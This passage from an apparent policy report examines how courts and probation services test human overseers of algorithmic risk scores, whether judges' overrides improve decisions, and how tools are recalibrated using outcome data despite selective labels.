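A court could plant wrong scores to test whether people follow them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) proposes studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers check whether they detect faulty outputs and correctly override them. For risk scores, the test could use closed cases so that false scores would not harm defendants.

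Suppose a probation service picks 100 old cases with a correct score of "low". Three officers who have never seen a case before each assess it. One gets no score, one gets the correct score, and one gets a version that the testers have changed to "high". Chance decides which officer gets which version. The results might look like this:

| Version of the same 100 cases | Rated "low" | Rated "high" |
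|---|---|---|
| No score | 80 | 20 |
| Correct score ("low") | 90 | 10 |
| False score ("high") | 55 | 45 |

Officers accepted the false score in 45 cases, but they would have rated about 20 of these people as high risk without any score. The false score added about 25 wrong ratings, give or take roughly 13 for a sample of this size. The middle row shows that officers rejected a correct score in 10 cases. Without this row, an officer who distrusted every score would appear to be an excellent overseer, because they would reject all the false ones.

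An officer may also reject a false score without detecting the error. The officers should give their reasons, so that the testers can distinguish those who found the misplaced conviction from those who only had a different impression of the defendant.

The errors chosen for the test determine what it can show. If the score rests on a conviction that is missing from the file, a careful officer can find the mistake. An error like the Dutch formula swap is not visible in the file, so a low detection rate would show that the service needs technical checks, not that its officers are biased.

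The service could use the same method to compare designs, by showing half the officers the score from the start and the rest only after they record a judgment. To test for selective adherence, it could give some officers a file with an address in a poor neighbourhood and others the same file with an address in a wealthy one. If officers accept the false "high" score more often for the poor defendant, the difference must come from the address or from chance.

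Laux and Ruschemeier see the lack of any outside standard for a court's rulings as an obstacle to proving automation bias. Planting errors also avoids this problem. The testers know which scores are false because they changed them, so they don't need to know the right decision or whether the person later reoffended.

The main drawback of testing is that officers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual. A service could reduce this by mixing test cases into regular training throughout the year. Testing is also expensive. Langer and colleagues warn that it requires staff with expertise in psychological research, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after the software or personnel change.

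A checklist would be much cheaper. Langer and colleagues suggest possible items, such as whether the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. A probation service could tick all of these with a signed attendance sheet from a training session and a screenshot of the button, without anyone observing how an officer responds to a wrong score.

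Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. These conditions help show what a checklist can cover. An auditor can read in the rules whether officers may reject a score and can check whether they have access to the file, but can learn only by observation whether a tired officer still opens that file at the end of the day. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer. Automation bias always requires such a test, because a checklist cannot show whether officers follow wrong scores.

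### Whether warnings and training help

Sterz and colleagues report that some studies found a benefit from training overseers or showing them how confident the system is, but the results were not consistent.

The effect of a warning seems to depend on its content. In an experiment cited by Laux and Ruschemeier, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) told some participants choosing job applicants that the software could make errors, and told others that they were responsible for the decision. Only the warning about errors led participants to check the software's suggestions more thoroughly. Participants who checked more also chose better-suited applicants. A probation service might therefore do better to show officers real mistakes the tool has made than to remind them that the final decision is theirs.

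*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* nevertheless cites research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias. The two findings are compatible because reading a sentence about responsibility is different from having to defend a decision to someone. Judges in open court already have to defend their decisions, but an officer whose reports nobody questions does not.

Explanations have helped less than their supporters hoped. In the parole experiment, showing participants the chart about the system's ethnic bias lowered their agreement with its recommendations from 58.9% to 56.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chart made participants' decisions more even across racial groups than their unaided decisions, but it also made the system harder to use. When Daish and colleagues asked how biased the chart showed the system to be, participants answered correctly only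 65% of the time.

Reducing workload, which Laux and Ruschemeier count among the likely causes, may help even officers who have never heard of automation bias.

Any of these measures could also make people reject more correct scores, which is a bigger problem when wrong scores are rare. Suppose a warning raises the share of wrong scores that officers reject from 55% to 70%, but raises the share of correct scores they reject from 10% to 30%. If 20 in every 1,000 scores are wrong, officers will reject 3 more wrong scores and 196 more correct ones. The warning would then be worthwhile only if the officers' own ratings in those 196 cases were nearly as good as the tool's.

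## When overriding a score improves the decision

All three designs let a person override the score and make the final decision. An override helps only if the tool was wrong about that case, so the benefit depends on how well people choose when to override. Overrides improve decisions overall only if the benefit of using information the tool lacks outweighs the harm from noise, such as reactions to a defendant's manner.

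Suppose a court reviews 100 overrides and knows how every defendant would have behaved if released. The tool had recommended detention for people with an average risk of 55% and release for people with an average risk of 15%.

| Override | Cases | Corrections | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, against a recommendation to detain | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Detention, against a recommendation to release | 40 | 10 | 30 |
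| Total | 100 | 46 | 54 |

An override in the first row corrects the score if the defendant commits no crime and attends court after release, while one in the second row does so if the defendant would have committed a crime or missed court if released.

These judges had useful private information. If they had picked the same number of people at random, they would have made only 27 corrections in the first row and 6 in the second. But their overrides still did more harm than good. The 40 people they detained had a risk of 25%, well above the 15% for their group but too low for detention to prevent more mistakes than it caused.

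Both kinds of mistake count equally in the totals. A court that considered a wrongful detention more than 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful release would approve of these overrides. But such a court should raise the tool's threshold for recommending detention to about 70%, which would release most of the 55% group without overrides.

### Sixty-two bail judges

A real court can't fill in the second row, because it never learns what detained people would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to compare judges with a tool despite this gap. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020.

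The city's tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges rejected 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release. Because the tool recommended release much more often, harsh overrides still outnumbered lenient ones, by 3,784 to 3,142.

The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so the comparison measures whom a judge releases rather than how many. If a judge released 85 of 100 defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 85 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again, and compared that with how many of the judge's 85 did. A judge who is more lenient than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order would release the same 85 people and get the same result.

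The method works because the city in effect assigned cases at random among the judges on a given shift, so the judges faced similar defendants. The researchers used the results of the most lenient judges to help estimate what the people detained by stricter judges would have done if released.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random.

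The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool is more reliable than the estimate of how many did worse than chance. When the researchers changed their method, the type of misconduct or the group of defendants, the first estimate stayed between 74% and 98%, while the second ranged from 20% to 92%. The second depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those they did release. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the rate among those they detained would be only about 9%, which would mean they were detaining the safer defendants. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, which is enough to reverse that conclusion.

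Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main finding. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still describe the evidence on when overrides help as limited.

### What the better judges did differently

The researchers could not reliably rate individual judges, so they divided the judges into two groups by likely performance. The better group included every judge with more than a 10% chance of beating the tool. Although this threshold is low, the group as a whole beat the tool by 1.5 percentage points.

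The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts in the score, but they differed in how they used other facts in the pretrial report. Judges in this city usually decided from that report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so it contained most of their private information. The table shows how many percentage points each fact changed a defendant's chance of release when the score and the other recorded facts were the same.

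| Fact outside the score | Better judges | Worse judges |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 | −9.1 |
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 |
| Charge of violence against an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Aggravating circumstance noted by pretrial staff | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The worse judges gave more weight to an out-of-state address and a missing telephone number, which revealed little about risk. They gave too little weight to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, which did help to predict misconduct. Pretrial staff could also recommend overriding the tool, usually towards detention, and such a recommendation cut the chance of release by more than 20 percentage points in both groups. The last row shows only what an aggravating circumstance added to the effect of that recommendation, which is why the circumstance appears to make release more likely.

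These facts explain only a small part of the gap. The worse judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points compared with the tool. The researchers modeled these judges' usual habits from the facts in the report and found that applying them consistently would have raised misconduct by only 1.0 point. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from inconsistency. Applying the better judges' habits consistently would have worked about as well as using the tool, so their advantage came from something the model did not capture.

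One source of noise was hearing a shocking case, in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, the worse judges' release rate for defendants unconnected to the crime was 5.6 percentage points lower. The better judges' rate hardly changed, but the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). Across all judges, the extra detentions brought no detectable fall in misconduct.

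The better judges may also have had better results because of the conditions they set for release. They ordered pretrial supervision 13 percentage points more often and drug or alcohol treatment 9 points more often than the worse judges, who relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents crime, a judge who orders it will have better results even without being better at choosing whom to release. That would still be a reason to keep a human in the process, since the tool did not recommend treatment.

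A court could not easily identify the better judges from their backgrounds. Experience, sex, political party and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, the only clear link among several that the researchers tested.

### A fault that staff worked around

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the software labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call.

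For a time, a fault made the software read some facts about families as zero. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores staff saw with those they should have seen, using calls up to December 2017.

Staff investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because after home visits for the investigated calls in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores and for 15% of the others.

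The 57% also means that staff decisions matched most of the false labels. The labels may not have caused those decisions, since staff would have investigated some of these calls anyway. The researchers had no baseline because they could not work out which calls received before the tool was introduced would have been mislabelled by the fault.

The staff could correct for the fault because it affected facts they could look up. The software might miss a family's earlier contact with child services, but a worker could still find it in the county's records. The worker did not have to know that the score was wrong, because a long history of reports was reason enough to send someone. In the Dutch probation service, by contrast, the error was in the formula rather than the facts, so an officer who went back to the file would have found nothing wrong.

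The size of the errors probably mattered too. Some families' risk of removal appeared more than 12 points too low on the 20-point scale, but staff still investigated them as often as families with correct high scores. A Dutch officer would have had to notice an error of only a few percentage points.

The hotline staff had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and the researchers ask whether people trained with the score from the start would do as well. They are unsure whether the software should have displayed the facts behind each score. Seeing those facts might have helped staff spot the false zeros, or staff might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

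People may correct errors better in one direction than the other, and that direction can vary. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the Maryland judges in Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of miscalculated sentences tended to discount recommendations that were too high but to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. The hotline staff, by contrast, did more to correct scores that were too low.

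### Overrides in probation and corrections

Studies of probation avoid much of the selective labels problem, because the people scored live in the community and researchers can see whether police arrest them again. US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which assigns one of four risk levels, from low to high. An officer who thinks the level is wrong may change it with a supervisor's approval. Some changes follow a standing policy, such as the one for people convicted of sex offences, and any other change needs a written justification.

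Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016), analysed 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013. Officers overrode 9% of them, and only 2% of those overrides lowered the risk level. The table shows how many people were arrested within a year.

| Original PCRA level | Level left unchanged | Moved up to high |
|---|---|---|
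| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | n/a |

The people whom officers moved to a higher risk level had almost exactly as many arrests as others with the same original PCRA level. If the officers had spotted dangers that the PCRA missed, the people they moved up should have had more.

Closer supervision might have hidden a real difference. Officers had 3.1 contacts a month with low-risk people they had moved to high risk, compared with 1.1 for those they left at low risk. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) dismiss this explanation because the overall arrest rate for people with overrides was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted risk levels. That argument fails because both totals count the same people, so they have to be equal. A stronger argument is that supervision would have had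 to cut the arrest rate from about 32% to 4% in the low group, and also bring the other two groups down to the rates of their original levels. Supervision may have had a smaller effect, but it is unlikely to have hidden a gap that large.

The 2020 study covered 259,571 people assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them, and only about 1% of the overrides lowered it. Among the people whose levels were changed, the AUC for predicting arrests within two years fell from 0.67 with the original levels to 0.56 with the adjusted ones.

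Most of that fall is weak evidence about officers' judgment of individuals, because policy let officers place people convicted of sex offences in the top level whatever their score. After those overrides, nearly everyone in the group had the same rating, and the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Discretionary overrides are a fairer test of that judgment, and after them the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63. Officers' most common reason for discretionary overrides was substance abuse, which the PCRA already counts.

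Two Canadian studies summarised by Cohen and colleagues found similar losses in accuracy. Wormith and colleagues (2012) studied about 26,000 people. Officers overrode the tool for 35% of those convicted of sex offences and 15% of the others, and more often raised the risk level than lowered it. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) studied 388 young people, and every override raised the risk level.

Excessive caution does not fully explain why overrides reduce accuracy. Guay and Parent (2018) found 237 overrides in a sample of 3,646 people. Although 144 of these lowered the risk level, the AUC fell for the people whose scores were overridden. In Ohio, McCafferty (2015) found that overrides reduced accuracy among 11,008 young people, but the fall could have been due to chance. The review cites no study in which overrides made a tool more accurate, and the bail study published in 2025 found a similar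 result for most judges.

### When a wrong prediction can be a right decision

All these comparisons treat an override as a prediction of reoffending, but a judge at sentencing may have another aim, as Virginia's judges did when they were lenient towards young defendants. If such a defendant reoffends, the override counts as an error even though the sentence may have been just.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem, because the researcher leaves out something the judge was trying to achieve. It is less of a problem for the bail study, since the law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, in case the judges worried more about serious crimes than missed court dates, and 91% of judges still did worse than the tool.

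Rambachan (2024) assumed less about judges' aims and reached a more cautious result. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it estimated that at least 20% of judges in another set of bail cases made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This figure is a minimum and comes from different data, so it does not contradict the 90%, but it shows how much assessments of judges depend on the aims researchers assume they have.

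The defence is weaker for probation officers, because under federal policy they are supposed to override the PCRA when it misstates someone's risk. Some of the reasons officers gave had little to do with risk, such as electronic monitoring and unpaid financial penalties, which create work whether or not the person is dangerous. Those may be good reasons to see someone more often, but they do not justify a higher risk rating, which a later reader could take to mean that the person is more dangerous.

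Courts and probation services could separate the two kinds of override by asking decision-makers to record their own estimate of the risk and, separately, any other reason for the decision. Someone could then check the estimate against later arrests, and the defendant could challenge the other reason on appeal. If the record contains only the final decision, a judge whose prediction turns out to be wrong can claim afterwards that the decision was based on justice rather than risk.

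### Who should have the power to override

If only one judge in ten beats the tool, a court might want to let that judge override freely and hold the others to the recommendation. A judge's past performance partly predicts later performance. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose earlier record predicted a result 1 point worse than the tool's was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half.

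But individual records are too noisy for such a rule. The average judge in the study released about 500 defendants in nearly three and a half years. In a sample that size, chance can move a judge's misconduct rate by about 3 points either way, which is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the tool. A court that ranked its judges this way would take the power to override from some good judges and leave it with some bad ones. The court would also have to compare judges at equal release rates, or they could improve their records by detaining more people.

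Limiting certain kinds of override is easier than limiting the overrides of certain people. In the table of 100 overrides, releasing people against the tool's advice did good, while detaining them against it did harm. A court with that pattern could let judges release freely but ask a second judge to review any detention that the tool advised against. The federal data slightly support treating the two directions differently. The 20 moderate-risk people whom officers moved down one level were arrested at about the rate of their new level, but 20 people are far too few to justify a rule.

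Requiring a supervisor's approval is not much of a safeguard by itself. Supervisors had to approve the federal overrides, and those overrides still did not improve the prediction. Supervisors might do better if they had to answer a specific question, such as whether the score already includes the officer's reason.

A probation service can set such conditions for its own staff. Judicial independence makes this harder in a court, because it protects judges from outside direction in the cases they decide. If an administrator made the score binding on a judge with a poor record, the score would in effect determine the outcome of that judge's cases. A defendant with an unusual but important fact would also need to be assigned a judge who was still free to act on it. In the European Union, a judge without the power to override could not serve as the human overseer that the AI Act will require for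 high-risk systems.

Giving judges private reports on their own overrides would interfere less. Angelova and colleagues suggest regular feedback on released defendants who got into trouble, so that judges can learn which facts matter. Since the worse judges overreacted to a single violent crime, the reports should cover successful releases too.

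## Using outcomes to correct the tool

Courts can use records of defendants' behavior after release to correct the tool as well as the judge. This outcome feedback is separate from the feedback design.

New York City has taken its tool for predicting court attendance through most of the cycle. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit organisation under contract to the city, interviews people after arrest and scores them from 0 to 25. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) describes the scoring: everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for facts that predict missed hearings, such as a pending case or having no telephone. A high score means low risk, unlike on the PSA. The judge sees the score, a recommendation and the share of people with similar scores who attended every hearing. The agency then tracks attendance and compares it with the predicted rate. If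 the two differ, it can recalibrate the tool, which changes the probability attached to each score, or retrain it, which changes how it calculates scores. If neither helps, the agency can withdraw the tool.

### Three kinds of evidence

Outcomes are not the only evidence that a tool needs correcting. Overrides and software tests reveal different faults, and reveal them sooner.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses | Typical delay |
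|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Probabilities that are too high or too low, or a group that the tool ranks badly | Errors about people the court detained | Months or years |
| Overrides with reasons | Facts the tool lacks or has wrong, or a cut-off that judges reject | Whether the judge or the tool was right | Days |
| Software tests | Software that departs from the intended formula | A correctly programmed formula that doesn't suit the local population | Hours |

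A software test could have caught OxRec's swapped formulas, but probably not the problem with Pennington County's court-date score, which showed up only in attendance records.

Overrides are the hardest of the three to interpret. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 first hearings from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of all hearings and nearly 80% of those for felony charges. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that judges followed that recommendation in only about half of nonviolent felony cases and less than a third of violent ones.

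Validation studies with data from 2022 and 2023 found that the tool predicted court attendance well, and attendance is what New York's law asks judges to consider. The many overrides therefore don't necessarily mean that the tool is bad. The judges may have been thinking about the seriousness of the charge or the danger to the public, neither of which the score measures. Recorded reasons would help to show why they overrode it.

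The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment Validation Plan* also calls for less formal evidence from trained observers, who sit in courtrooms and note when a lawyer or judge disputes information in the report or questions the assessment. Their notes could reveal wrong inputs that would never appear in attendance figures.

### The people missing from the records

Selective labels are the main obstacle to learning from outcomes. Suppose 1,000 people have the same score, and judges use what they hear in court to detain 400 and release the rest. "Failing" means missing court or committing a crime if released.

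| Decision | People | True risk | Would fail if released | Failures on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 20% | 120 | 120 |
| Detained | 400 | 50% | 200 | Unknown |
| All | 1,000 | 32% | 320 | 120 out of 600, or 20% |

If the developers retrain the tool on these records, it will give everyone with this score a risk of 20%. That is right for the kind of person judges have been releasing but too low for the group as a whole. If a court releases anyone below 25%, the tool would then recommend releasing all 1,000 people. The court would expect 200 failures but get 320 if its judges complied. If a programmer mistakenly recorded detained people as having stayed out of trouble, the estimate would fall further, to 12%.

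The records understate the risk only because these judges were good at spotting dangerous people and detained them. If judges mostly detained the safer people instead, the records would overstate it.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, extending their 2020 methods for studying judges, point out that selective labels also make it harder to measure discrimination by algorithms. Suppose a second group of 1,000 people has the same true risks, but judges treat this group more harshly and detain 600. If the 400 they release have a risk of 15%, the recorded risk will be 15% for this group and 20% for the other, although both have a true risk of 32%. A tool trained on those records would rate the harshly treated group as safer, and a researcher relying on the same records would conclude that the rating was correct.

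Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in 2026 that validation studies often pay too little attention to how the outcomes they use came about.

### Estimating what detained people would have done

The simplest remedy is imputation, which estimates each missing outcome from recorded facts. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment*, published in June 2020, describes how the researchers who rebuilt New York's tool used this method. They trained a statistical model on cases from 2009 to 2013, then used it to estimate whether each person detained in 2014 would have missed a hearing.

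In 2014, 13.0% of released people missed a court date. The published rates, which include estimates for detained people, imply an average of about 15.3% across both groups. Since about 16% of people stayed in custody throughout, the model's estimates for them must have averaged roughly 27%, about twice the rate among people released.

Imputation assumes that released and detained people with the same recorded facts are equally risky, so it misses anything the judge learned only in the courtroom. In the example, a model that uses more facts than the score does might estimate the detained people's risk at 35%. The estimate for the whole group would then rise from 20% to 26%, which is closer to the truth but still 6 points too low.

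Differences between judges can reveal some of what imputation misses. Suppose the 600 releases above are typical of strict judges, and that lenient judges with similar cases release 800 out of 1,000, of whom 200 fail. The lenient judges release 200 more people and have 80 more failures, so the extra people have a risk of about 40%, even though no recorded fact identifies them as riskier.

This subtraction works only if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar people. The lenient judges must also release everyone the strict ones would have released, plus some others. This second condition is doubtful if judges disagree about who is dangerous, and bail judges do seem to read the same facts differently. The method also can't measure the risk of the 200 people whom even the lenient judges detained. In the example their risk is 60%, but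 a researcher could only guess that by extending the trend.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this near-random assignment to compare judges with an algorithm. The algorithm combined many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

In the example, such a comparison can be made without guessing any outcomes. The lenient judges released 800 people, all of whom have outcomes on record. Suppose a new tool that uses more facts chose 200 of them to detain. If 90 of those 200 had failed, 110 failures would remain among the other 600 people. The strict judges also released 600 people and had 120 failures. The tool would therefore have led to about 8% fewer failures than the strict judges had, without jailing anyone extra.

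In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm could have either cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

The simulations assume that the court follows the algorithm's recommendations. They measure how much better the predictions could be. A court that only shows judges a score should expect a much smaller improvement, as the Dane County trial found. Later work, including the bail study that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025, supports the basic finding.

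### Bounds and cautious changes

A court that distrusts all these assumptions can calculate the best and worst cases instead. The true number of failures lies between 120, if none of the 400 detained people would have failed, and 520, if all of them would have. Extra assumptions or releases narrow the range.

| What the court assumes or knows | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
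| Only the outcomes of the 600 people released | 12% | 52% |
| Detained people are at least as risky as released ones | 20% | 52% |
| They are also at most three times as risky | 20% | 36% |
| The lenient judges' 800 outcomes, with no assumption about the other 200 people | 20% | 40% |

The true figure of 32% falls inside every range. The third row has the narrowest range, but it depends on the number three, which someone has to justify. The range in the last row requires only that cases be similar across judges, and it is narrow because the lenient judges released more people.

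Bounds can also guide changes to a decision rule. A cautious court adopts a new rule only if, in the worst case the data allow, it would do no more harm than the present one. Suppose the court counts each failure as one unit of harm and each detention as half a unit. The strict judges' practice then does 120 + 400 × 0.5 = 320 units of harm and the lenient judges' practice does 200 + 200 × 0.5 = 300, so the court can safely switch from the strict practice to the lenient one. Releasing everyone would do between 200 and 400 units. Since 400 is more than 300, the court keeps the lenient practice. That is the right choice in this example, because releasing everyone would actually do 320 units. But the same caution would also block a good change whenever the data could not rule out a worse result.

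A randomised trial gives firmer evidence because chance decides which cases fall under the new rule. A trial could, for example, use one cut-off for recommending detention in half of all cases and a higher one in the rest. But judges may respond differently once the rule applies everywhere. Raji and Liu model this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). In one version of their model, judges have limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings and are less likely to follow each one as the number grows. A lower cut-off would then produce more warnings but weaken the effect of each. In another, judges lose trust in a tool as they see it make mistakes.

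Because of selective labels, only mistaken releases come to light, so judges could lose trust mainly in the lenient recommendations.

Raji and Liu explored their models by simulating changes to the Dane County experiment, so they have not shown that real judges behave this way. A court could test whether they do by varying the share of cases in which different judges see the score. Economists have used this kind of two-level trial for other policies, but researchers have rarely applied it to people working with algorithms.

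### Recalibrating and retraining

Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities but keeps everyone in the same order. If 45% of the people to whom a tool assigns a 30% risk of failure do fail, the agency replaces 30% with 45%. The AUC stays the same, so recalibration can't repair a tool that ranks people badly. Retraining can improve the ranking by estimating new weights or choosing new inputs, but it needs more data and creates a new formula that somebody has to program and test.

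New York has done both. In November 2019 the agency replaced a tool it had used since 2003. Two research teams tested about 2,000 ways of measuring a person's record and community ties, and kept eight factors. The new tool no longer considers whether the person has a job or expects anyone to come to the first hearing. The AUC rose only slightly, from 0.670 to 0.677.

The recommendations changed far more than the predictions did. On the same past cases, the old tool recommended unconditional release for 34.8% of people and the new one for 88.4%. The researchers had set the new cut-offs to recommend release for as many people as possible without raising the projected number of missed hearings above the number that resulted from judges' decisions in 2014. That was a policy choice, and the 0.007 gain in AUC would not have produced such a large increase in release recommendations on its own.

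The recalibration came after Kitzmiller and Gewirtz's *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (2025). The New York City Criminal Justice Agency announced new attendance rates on 2 March 2026 in *Updating the Data* (2026). The agency did not change the points for each factor or the cut-offs for each recommendation. The table compares the rates in the agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) with the original rates and with early results that Peterson reported from the tool's first four months.

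| Score | Attendance rate from 2014 cases | Early results, November 2019 to March 2020 | Rate since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93.0% | 97.7% | 96% |
| 23–24 | 89.1% | 95.2% | 93% |
| 21–22 | 86.8% | 93.9% | 89% |
| 19–20 | 82.3% | 90.1% | 83% |
| 16–18 | 76.3% | 83.5% | 72% |
| 12–15 | 71.0% | 75.7% | 62% |
| 9–11 | 63.0% | 61.6% | 48% |
| 7–8 | 56.8% | 52.9% | 42% |
| 4–6 | 49.9% | 44.6% | 33% |
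| 0–3 | 41.7% | 36.1% | 30% |

The original attendance rates were a little too low for people with high scores and much too high for people with low ones. A judge would have read that half of people with a score of 5 attend every hearing, when the updated figure is a third. Checking only the average would not have exposed this, because with the mix of scores from 2014, both the old and new rates imply that about 85% of people attend every hearing. An agency therefore has to compare predictions with outcomes at each score.

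The new rates still rise steadily with the score, so the points still rank people sensibly, which made recalibration a reasonable first step.

It also reopens the question of where to set the cut-offs. Someone charged with a misdemeanour still gets a recommendation for unconditional release at a score of 12, although the predicted chance of missing a hearing in that range has risen from 29% to 38%. The researchers' original method would probably not raise the cut-off, because high scorers now miss fewer hearings than predicted, so people with low scores can miss more without exceeding the overall limit. A court that cares about the risk each person poses, rather than the overall limit, might want a different rule.

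Part of the fall in the low scorers' rates may be a correction for selective labels. In January 2020, New York's bail reform ended bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, so judges had to release many people they might previously have held. If those people were riskier than their records suggested, the imputation would have underestimated their risk, and their real outcomes would now lower the rates. Other changes since 2014 in who gets arrested or how long cases take could also have lowered the rates. It is also unclear from the agency's guide whether the new rates include estimates for people who remained in custody.

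### When the outcomes themselves mislead

Even complete records can mislead, because a rearrest depends on the police as well as on the person. Suppose 30% of released people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police catch half of the offenders in one and a third in the other. The recorded rearrest rates would be 15% and 10%. Outcome feedback would then support a tool that rates people in the more heavily policed neighbourhood as one and a half times as risky, and collecting more data would make the false difference look more certain.

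Missed hearings are a better measure in this respect, because the court has a record of every hearing. But the count still depends on judges' discretion. New York's researchers counted a missed hearing only if the judge issued an arrest warrant and did not suspend it, so judges who are more patient with absences have fewer recorded failures.

Measuring outcomes before cases finish causes a different error. When the pandemic closed New York's courts in March 2020, only about 40% of the cases in Peterson's early results had finished. Peterson warned that attendance would fall as the others resumed, since people still had hearings to miss. The 2026 rates are lower in every score range, by 14 percentage points for scores of 12 to 15. If the agency had updated its rates in the summer of 2020, judges would have seen figures that were far too high for many people. But because it waited for complete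 data, judges kept using the 2014 rates until 2026.

Some delay is unavoidable. To build the tool, the researchers followed each case until it ended or until 18 months after the end of the year of arrest. For someone arrested in January, that could mean almost two and a half years. A tool that predicts reoffending within two years of release from prison needs at least two years of follow-up after release.

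The longer an agency waits, the more likely the law is to change. New York's bail reform took effect about seven weeks after the new tool was introduced, so even the early results include cases from before and after the change. Using only data from after the reform would make the sample more relevant but smaller.

The tool also affects the data that its developers will use to correct it. NCJR, a research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, produced a second version of a pretrial tool called PRINS by estimating new weights from cases collected after the first version came into use. If judges followed the first version even partly, it influenced whose outcomes were in the data.

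Outcome data are especially likely to miss mistakes that make a tool too harsh. Suppose a tool gives 100 people a risk of 60% when their true risk is 20%. If judges detain all of them, the next set of data will contain no evidence of the mistake. If judges override the tool and release 30, about 6 will fail, and an analyst can see that 60% was probably too high, though judges may have picked the safest 30. Mistakes that make a tool too lenient tend to get corrected, because people wrongly rated as safe are released and their failures are recorded. Strict limits on overrides would therefore remove much of the evidence a court needs to discover that its tool is too harsh.

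Conditions of release can also hide a person's risk. New York's guide suggests considering supervised release for people with low scores, and supervision is meant to bring them back to court. If it works, they will look more reliable than they would be without it. The guide presents its rates as the likelihood of attending after release without supervision. If the data behind those rates include supervised people, a judge who trusts the rate and drops the supervision could see more missed court dates than expected.

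### Duties to keep checking

Some American laws require regular checks of risk tools. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Department of Justice to review and validate PATTERN every year and publish the results. PATTERN estimates federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. A review in January 2021 documented discrepancies in some of the measures used to create it. Consultants and prison researchers then corrected them, and the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79 for the corrected version, PATTERN 1.3.

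The reviews have appeared slightly less than once a year. The fourth, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), followed two in 2021 and one in 2023. It covers reoffending, changes in prisoners' scores over time, and differences between racial and ethnic groups. Selective labels should be less of a problem for these reviews than in bail cases, because most prisoners are eventually released whatever their score.

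A 2019 California law required every local pretrial agency that uses a risk tool to validate it by 1 July 2021 and to make the studies public, according to a validation report from Fresno County.

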